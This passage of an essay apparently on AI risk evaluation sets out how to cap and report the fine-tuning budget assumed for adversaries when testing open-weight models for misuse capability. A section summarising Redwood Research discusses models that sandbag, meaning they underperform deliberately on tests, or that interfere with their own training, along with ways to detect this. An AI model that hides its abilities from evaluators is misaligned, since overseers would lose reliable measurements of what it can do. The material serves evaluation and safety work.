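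The Commission chose a relative figure because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model, so a fixed amount would treat people who modify small models differently from people who modify large ones. That scaling makes the figure unsuitable for describing adversaries, whose funds don't grow with the size of the model. A cap of a third would assume that the same group had $250,000 to modify a model that cost $750,000 to train and $17 million to modify one that cost $50 million.

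The percentages are still useful for comparing tests across models of different sizes and for showing how large an assumed budget is relative to the original effort. For example, OpenAI's seven-figure adversary could spend at least 13% of the cost of the gpt-oss-120b run, a larger share than for any technique in the review by Davidson and colleagues. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach its one-third criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking, so a test at that level would be demanding by today's standards.

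### Waiting for a better open model

If an equally good or better open model will appear in four months, an adversary planning a year of fine-tuning could get further by waiting and starting from the newer model. On this argument, the assessor need only consider what an adversary could do with the present model in four months.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of six to seven months for hacking in October. The true gap may be wider, since *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private benchmarks could exaggerate the gap if the companies hosting open models for the testers run them badly.

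These estimates apply most directly to a developer at the closed frontier who is deciding whether to release the weights or is worried about theft. For that developer, a gap of four months means that others will probably offer an open model of similar ability within about four months. Most developers of open-weight models are not at the closed frontier. They need to know how soon another open model will overtake theirs. That may take much less time, and the gap between open and closed models doesn't measure it.

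This limits calendar time rather than money. Four months contain about 87 working days, enough for 17 rounds of training at the earlier pace of five working days per round. A group that ran 100 GPUs throughout would use 288,000 GPU hours, at a cost of about $1 million. A richer group could use far more GPU hours in the same time.

The expected arrival of a better model is a doubtful limit even on the adversary's time. An adversary who spends four months building a dataset can reuse it on the next model, along with the tests and the experience of what worked, and loses only the GPU hours. A newer model may also be stronger in general but worse for the adversary's purpose, for instance because its developer filtered the training data more thoroughly. And one could use the same argument to excuse every release, because the better model that arrives in four months will itself have a successor.

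The expected delay is more useful for estimating how long a release makes a difference. If a developer openly releases a model four months before a comparable one would have appeared anyway, adversaries get access roughly four months earlier. How much harm that allows depends on whether defenders would have used that time to prepare.

### Combining three of the limits

The adversary's means, the cost of training from scratch and the cheapest other route can be combined because each describes a budget above which the released model makes less difference, or none, to what the adversary can do. The cap is the smallest:

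cap = min(M, S, R)

Here M is what the adversary could spend on fine-tuning after its other expenses, S is the cost of training a comparable model, and R is the full cost of the cheapest other way the adversary could reach the capability threshold.

The table works this out for a model that costs as much to train as gpt-oss-120b. The small group has $1 million, of which it needs $600,000 for premises, equipment and materials. The two state budgets are RAND's figures for a single operation by a capable state and by one of the most capable states. RAND was describing theft, so the figures serve here only as examples of a modest and a very large state project. The small group could instead use the invented rival model that reaches the threshold at $150,000. The states have a higher threshold, for help to experts, and the example assumes no existing model reaches it.

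| | Small group | State with $10 million | State with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's means (M) | $400,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Training a comparable model (S) | $7.4 million | $7.4 million | $7.4 million |
| Cheapest other route (R) | $150,000 | None found | None found |
| Cap | $150,000 | $7.4 million | $7.4 million |

For the small group, the rival model sets the cap at $150,000. The new model reaches the threshold at $91,000, so its release makes the dangerous capability cheaper. Without a rival, the cap would be $400,000, the limit of the group's own means. The cost of training a model of this size from scratch doesn't affect the cap for this group, which couldn't afford even a run the size of gpt-oss-20b's.

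Both states have enough money that the cost of training sets the same cap for each, but the release matters far more to the poorer state. If it trained its own model, it would have $2.6 million left for fine-tuning, whereas with the released model it could spend the full $10 million. Suppose every tenfold increase in the fine-tuning budget adds 10 points to the score. The release then adds about 10 × log₁₀(10/2.6), or 6 points. For the state with $1 billion, the same calculation gives 0.03 points, too few for any test to detect.

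With a more expensive model, the state with $10 million may not be able to train its own. If training a comparable model costs $50 million, the estimate for GPT-4, that state's cap becomes the $10 million it has. The richer state would give up 5% of its budget to train one, and the release would be worth about 0.2 points to it.

For a rich state, then, the assessor should ask how much time the release saves, rather than look at the score. With 1,000 GPUs, 2.1 million GPU hours take about three months, and with 10,000 they take about nine days. A state that has never trained such a model would probably need much longer to recruit engineers, gather data and learn from failed runs. One that already has a comparable model would save almost nothing. An assessor could ask specialists how long each stage would take the state in question, and whether saving that time would change what its weapons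 programme could achieve.

R is the hardest of the rule's inputs to measure. If the assessor hasn't fine-tuned the rivals, it is safer to leave R out and let M or S set the cap. If a cheap alternative exists, the cap will then be too high, and the assessor will do some extra testing.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Two of the three limits in the rule, training from scratch and the cheapest other route, apply only to marginal risk. The third, the adversary's means, also applies to absolute risk, which is the total danger from adversaries who have the model, whatever else they could have used. So someone who cares about absolute risk would test the small group's model at $400,000 rather than $150,000.

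The difference can decide the verdict. If the rival reaches the threshold at $60,000, the rule caps the budget there, and on the invented curve the new model scores about 57% and passes. But the group has $400,000, and at that budget the new model scores nearly 64%. The group can cross the threshold with either model, so a developer who withholds the new one gives up its benefits without making anyone safer. However, a report that puts the model below the threshold would give a false impression of what this group can do.

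Lawmakers have mostly started from marginal risk. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 1047 counted a capability as hazardous if it enabled harms that would be much harder to cause without the model, even if the capability appeared only after fine-tuning. OpenAI likewise gave marginal risk extra weight for gpt-oss. The reasoning is strong for a single release decision, because the developer's choice causes only the difference between what happens if it releases the model and what happens if it doesn't.

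This argument for a cap is much weaker for a series of decisions because small steps can add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Suppose the first model needs $10 million of fine-tuning to reach a threshold and each new release needs 30% less than the one before. Each assessor can report that the new release makes the capability only somewhat cheaper. But after seven further releases the cost is about $820,000, within reach of a criminal organization, and after thirteen it is about $97,000. The cap falls too, because each release becomes the cheapest alternative in the next assessment. Assessors therefore test with smaller and smaller budgets, while the capability they treat as already available keeps rising.

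Two companies that each plan to publish a model of similar strength can also both justify their releases by truthfully saying that their model adds little to the other's. Whether this is a good justification depends on whether the other company would have gone ahead anyway. If restraint by one developer makes restraint by others more likely, through regulation or shared norms, a comparison with today's models underestimates what that restraint would achieve.

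A regulator could keep a marginal comparison from drifting by fixing the baseline at a date, so that assessors in 2028 would still compare new models with what was available in 2026 and the small steps would add up. The final text of SB 1047 instead excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources "other than a covered model". A developer could not have defended a release by pointing out that another very large model already gave the same answers. The bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuned from such models beyond the bill's threshold, so smaller open models would still have counted as public sources.

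Every kind of baseline raises practical problems. Zhang warns that comparisons of marginal risk can mislead because they need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* supports marginal comparisons but cautions that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm the model could cause later. In DeepSeek-R1, its example, better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, and further fine-tuning can weaken the model's protections. It also suggests reserving the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed the closed frontier. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but a series of releases that each stay just below that frontier would never receive that evaluation.

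It is probably better to test up to the adversary's means and use the other two limits to interpret the score. For the small group, this means spending $400,000 rather than $150,000 on the largest test, a modest sum next to the $7.4 million it took to train the model. The assessor then knows both what the group could do and how much of that ability comes from the model's release. For a state with $1 billion, no assessor will spend that much on a test, so the cost of training a comparable model is a reasonable limit.

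## What a result at a given budget supports, and how to report it

Suppose a team fine-tunes an open-weight model with a budget of $200,000, and the model scores 55% on laboratory troubleshooting questions against a threshold of 60%. The score shows that someone with the same data, skill and money could get the model to about 55%, but a richer or more skilful team might still reach 60%.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish only lower bounds of this kind, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws in a benchmark covering a common type of software flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on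 a single attempt and all of them when it could retry.

Assessing misuse is easier than finding the limit of a model's capabilities, because misuse depends only on the capabilities that people can bring out. A score below the threshold can therefore support the conclusion that a particular adversary could not reach it, provided the testers were at least as good at improving the model as that adversary would be.

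### When the adversary has more

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match states, which have far more money and specialists. Evaluators also can't easily find out what a state could do, because governments keep that information secret. Zhang quotes a warning from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

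How much a state would spend depends partly on the model. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that as long as AI systems don't greatly exceed human abilities, sophisticated actors may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to invest in improving a model. If a model offers them something new, or saves them enough money, they may invest heavily. An assessor who assumes the same state spending as last year for a much more capable model may therefore set the budget too low.

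Outside evaluators can often do less with a model than even a modest adversary could. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often only let them send prompts and read the answers. The paper sorts access into three levels and puts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data in the middle one. An outside team without that access has a fine-tuning budget of zero, regardless of its funding.

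Outside evaluators also have little time. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, against the 20 business days that are appropriate under the EU Code. At the pace given earlier, five working days per training round, a week allows one round and 20 business days allow four. Charnock and colleagues write that teams with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build supporting software or repeat failed runs. METR's reviewers faced a similar limit when OpenAI asked only for advice it could implement in 14 business days. During a longer test, however, the developer may change the model and release a version that the evaluators never tested.

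### When the assessor has more

A small group would probably waste more runs than the developer's own team, so the developer's result can overstate what the group would achieve with the same budget. With the 20% chance of success per run used earlier, the developer needs 11 runs to be 90% sure of reaching a certain score. If the group's chance is only 5% per run, the group needs 45. At $5,000 a run, that comes to $55,000 for the developer and $225,000 for the group.

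*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers always putting in more quality-adjusted effort than the adversary would. The paper calls this conservative but probably a poor use of safety effort, and treats the right amount as an open question. The right amount seems to depend on the result. If a skilled team can't get the model to 60%, a less skilled group with the same resources almost certainly can't either, so the assessor can stop. If the skilled team does reach 60%, the assessor could ask people with the group's level of skill to repeat the work with public tools.

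This advantage shrinks once a developer releases a model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart say that attackers are then in essentially the same position as evaluators. The developer may also be ahead of attackers on one component of the budget and behind on another, as OpenAI may have been with gpt-oss, so an assessor should compare each component separately.

### Redwood's argument for a stand-in adversary

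*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, explains how a test could put an upper limit on what a human adversary can do. The assessor has a red team play the attacker, choosing one at least as dangerous as the adversary. If the red team can't get the capability out of the model, the adversary can't either. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably have more skill.

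The argument assumes that the red team has at least as much labour and skill as the adversary and, for fine-tuning, at least as much data and computing power. The 100 contractors may therefore be a good stand-in for lone terrorists who fine-tune the model themselves, but a poor one if an organized group fine-tunes it for them and publishes the result.

The argument also assumes, wrongly, that the model and the methods for improving it stay the same. Redwood points out that a red team can read the same published research as a terrorist, so it can keep up by repeating the test. That works if the weights remain secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a worse result, but not for an open-weight model, which the developer can't withdraw. Redwood also doubts that any developer could assemble a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. Before an open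 release, the assessor therefore has to forecast how much the methods will improve.

Redwood discusses a separate problem, which is that a model may do worse in a test than in use. It might, for example, sandbag (underperform deliberately). To rule this out, the assessor fine-tunes the model on one set of dangerous tasks and tests it on another. This works if three things are true:

- Whatever holds the model back on the test tasks also holds it back on the training tasks.
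- Training penalizes the poor performance.
- Training then actually removes it.

Some researchers worry that a model might deliberately interfere with its training, but Redwood is more concerned about ordinary failures, which could spoil a fine-tuning test even if the model isn't hiding anything. Expert-written examples are expensive, so the developer may have too few for supervised fine-tuning to bring out the skill. The examples may also teach an approach that suits people better than models. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, and a model trained to imitate the humans might lose that habit. RL avoids the need for human examples, but it will reward the wrong behaviour if graders can't tell good answers from bad ones.

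The set of tasks can also be too small. Suppose a model underperforms on just one of ten tasks, and the developer randomly splits them into five for training and five for testing. Half the time, the problem task will be in the test set, so the training won't have addressed it.

All of these failures produce a low score that looks like a lack of ability. An assessor can look for them by running the same procedure on a model with a known hidden skill, as *The Elicitation Game* did. Redwood notes, however, that such checks cover only skills the developer already knows how to bring out.

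### Extrapolating, adding a margin or lowering the pass mark

Suppose the team in the opening example also tested smaller budgets, using 1,000 questions each time. The model scored 47% at $12,500, 51% at $50,000 and 55% at $200,000. The adversary has $400,000. Each fourfold increase in budget added 4 points, so doubling the budget from $200,000 to $400,000 should add 2, and the team can extrapolate to a score of 57%.

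Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the extrapolated score has a standard error of about 1.9 points at $400,000 and 3.1 points at $2 million. Both figures assume the budget curve stays straight beyond the last measurement, which can't be checked with these data. Extrapolating to twice the largest measured budget is therefore reasonable, but the support for extrapolating to ten times that budget is weak.

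In an example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities, METR (2024) recommends that evaluators raise the measured score to allow for, say, several more months of elicitation, and then compare the adjusted score with the threshold. For an open-weight release, the adjustment should account for fine-tuning that others might do.

The second option is a safety margin, which the EU Code requires without setting its size. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) also recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins. The budget curve gives one way to judge the size. If each doubling of the budget adds g points, a margin of m points covers a budget larger than the one tested by a factor of

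2^(m/g)

If the score rises 2 points with each doubling of the fine-tuning budget, a 5-point margin covers a budget 5.7 times as large as the one tested. If it rises 4 points, the same margin covers only 2.4 times the tested budget. A team that hasn't measured this gain per doubling, g, can't tell which adversaries its margin covers.

On 195 general tasks, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's further training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then gave the agent better tools and a model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

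The 8-point figure might be too high, because METR chose tasks whose difficulty was likely to show differences between these agents. It might also be too low, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service and the tasks weren't focused on dangerous skills. The models date from 2023, so an assessor shouldn't reuse the figure for a model released in 2026.

The third option is to lower the pass mark, for example from 60% to 55%. This gives the same verdict as adding 5 points to the score, and a developer can announce it in advance. But the lower mark no longer corresponds to the level that experts judged dangerous. It also gives the same allowance to a team that tested at half the adversary's budget and a team that tested at a hundredth of it. The questions may not suit the new mark either. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises testing both at the critical level and within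 a margin of it, which requires some easier questions.

None of these methods replaces an adequate number of test questions and attempts. METR's protocol has evaluators repeat all the tasks until the 95% confidence interval falls below the threshold, and treat the model as above the threshold if it doesn't. They must correct for stopping early, because every extra look at the results is another chance to pass by luck. Repeating the test reduces only random error, so it can't make up for training the model badly.

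### A specimen budget statement

When Stelling and colleagues graded Microsoft's policy, they wanted more detail on the resources it assumes adversaries have and suggested that it specify the computing used for fine-tuning. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss has a similar gap, since it gives a rough computing budget for the adversary but not for the testers. A useful statement gives both budgets, as in the example below for the invented model that scored 55%.

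| | Assumed for the adversary | Used in the largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model | An organized group of eight, including one engineer who can fine-tune and two biologists (S4, P4, C2, I2, F3, T4 in Zhang's taxonomy) | One of the developer's engineers and two contract biologists |
| Who uses the model | Novices with science degrees, who download the group's published version | No users; the test measured answers to questions |
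| Examples | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Expert hours | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| GPU hours (H100) | 35,000 | 17,500 |
| Training runs | 30 small and 10 full | 15 small and 10 full |
| Engineering time | One person for six months | One person for three months |
| Total cost | $399,000 | $199,000 |

The rest of the statement would read as follows.

- Prices: $3.53 per H100 hour, the median advertised rate in mid-October 2026; $100 per expert hour; $150,000 a year for the engineer.
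- Cap: $400,000. The group has $1 million and needs $600,000 for premises, equipment and materials. Training a comparable model would cost about $7.4 million, so that limit doesn't apply.
- Scores with refusals removed: 47% at $12,500, 51% at $50,000 and 55% at $200,000, on 1,000 unpublished questions.
- Comparison models: two open-weight models that were already available. Each had the same 4,000 examples and its own search for settings, and they scored 50% and 53% at $200,000.
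- Tried without gain: RL on the 400 questions that a program could score.
- Not tried: continued pre-training, merging with other models, software that divides a task among several copies of the model, and an uplift trial with novices.
- Allowance: 2 points for extrapolating to $400,000 and a 5-point safety margin, giving 62%.
- Verdict: the developer treats the model as having reached the 60% threshold for novices who use a version trained by such a group.
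- Expiry: six months after the test, or sooner if someone publishes a better training method.

A reader can see why the developer treated the model as having reached the threshold despite measuring 55%. A critic who thinks the 5-point margin is too generous can remove it and get 57%. A critic who thinks the group could recruit four biologists can work out that another 2,000 expert hours would cost $200,000, putting the group over the cap unless the recruits worked unpaid. The result for the comparison models shows that the release would add about 2 points to what the group could already achieve with the same budget, so a developer concerned only with marginal risk might decide differently.

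The list of things that didn't work follows the practice of the AI Security Institute, whose researchers report negative as well as positive results. The list saves other teams from repeating the work and helps a reviewer distinguish a method that failed from one that nobody tried.

Such a statement could end with two declarations, which METR (2024) suggests in its elicitation guidelines. The testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, and someone later compares the projection with what the model actually did. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses, and when it wrote them it had not yet carried out a full evaluation under them. The later comparison should be easiest for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them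 and publish a score. By then the developer can't recall the model, but it can correct the margin for its next release.

### Registering the statement before the test

The developer should fill in the adversary's column before seeing any scores, so that it can't adjust the adversary to fit them. Zhang's proposal for ensuring this has three parts.

First, the developer describes its adversaries in its safety policy, using all six attributes. The report that accompanies each new model then explains how the tests reflected each attribute. Finally, an independent body checks the policy whenever it changes and the tests whenever a model comes out. It files the adversary's profile and the results in a public registry, leaving out details that could help an attacker. The registry would record when the developer submitted the profile, to show that it did so before the results were known. Zhang models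 the registry on the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials. Entries would be organized by attribute and tier, so that readers could see, for example, that nobody had tested for adversaries with more than $10 million.

Zhang supports the case for shared categories with a study of six major agencies that rate companies on environmental and social performance. The agencies' ratings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in what they chose to assess accounted for 38% of the disagreement. The researchers had to build a common taxonomy afterwards to compare the ratings. If assessors each describe adversaries in their own terms, their results will probably be just as hard to compare.

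For a fine-tuning budget, the developer should register everything in the adversary's column of the specimen, along with the budget levels, the price date, the pass mark and the rule for the safety margin. The testers can complete their column only after they finish. If they find a cheaper method halfway through, they should use it, because an adversary would, and file a dated amendment with the reason. They can report the score under both the original plan and the amended one.

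Amendments need this scrutiny because, as METR warns in its protocol, developers would have ample opportunity to design new tests to produce the result they want. METR nonetheless says that when a model crosses an early-warning threshold, the developer will often do best to pause and build better tests before taking expensive action.

A developer that registers a lone student with $1,000 as its assumed adversary and tests accordingly has followed the procedure, even if an organized group is the more likely trainer. Registration would at least let outsiders object before the release. The registry would need an independent body to run it, which Zhang's paper doesn't name, and cooperation from open-weight developers, most of whom haven't published a policy for that body to check. Until the registry exists, a developer could give its budget statement to outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues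 describe disclosures to such evaluators that range from yes-or-no attestations about internal tests to full reports. A budget statement would fall between these and reveal little that a competitor could use.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer needs to know whether each error makes the estimate of danger too high or too low. If the developer's verdict is "below the threshold", an error that understates the danger might make the verdict wrong, but one that overstates it won't. The reverse is true for a verdict of "above the threshold".

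Under METR's guidelines, evaluators correct failures that further training or a bug fix would easily remove, and treat the rest as genuine limits. METR acknowledges that this procedure underestimates a model if evaluators overlook an easily fixable failure, and overestimates it if they treat a genuine limit as fixable.

| Error | Effect on the estimated danger | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A label such as "well-resourced" without numbers | Unknown | An amount for each component of the budget |
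| Refusals counted as inability | Too low | Scores with refusals removed |
| One training run called an upper bound | Too low | Several runs, methods and budget levels |
| A novice's budget when a richer group could publish a trained version | Too low | Separate profiles of the trainer and the user |
| No figures for what the testers spent | Unknown, but too low if they spent less than the adversary would | Both columns of the specimen |
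| Comparison models tested without fine-tuning | Too high for marginal risk; no effect on absolute risk | The same training for every model |
| Best run chosen by its score on the final test | Too high | A separate set of tasks for choosing runs |
| Test questions in the training data | Too high | A check for overlap |
| Training software or data that the adversary couldn't get | Too high | A repeat with public tools |
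| Stale GPU prices | Too low if prices have since fallen, too high if they have risen | The chip, the price and the date |
| Stale estimate of expert time per example | Usually too low, because better models speed up drafting | Timings from a new batch of examples |

Stale prices can overstate the adversary's compute as well as understate it. H100 rental prices rose 35% between January and October 2026, so an assessor who used January's price in October would credit the adversary with about a third more GPU hours than it could afford. A verdict of "below the threshold" would still hold despite that error.

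A reviewer who finds errors in both directions can't assume they cancel out. In the specimen, the developer's engineer is probably more skilled than the group's, which pushes the score up, and the test used half the group's budget, which pushes it down. The team has an estimate of the budget's effect, 2 points, but none of the engineer's. Having a less experienced engineer repeat the $50,000 test would provide one, at about an eighth of the group's budget.
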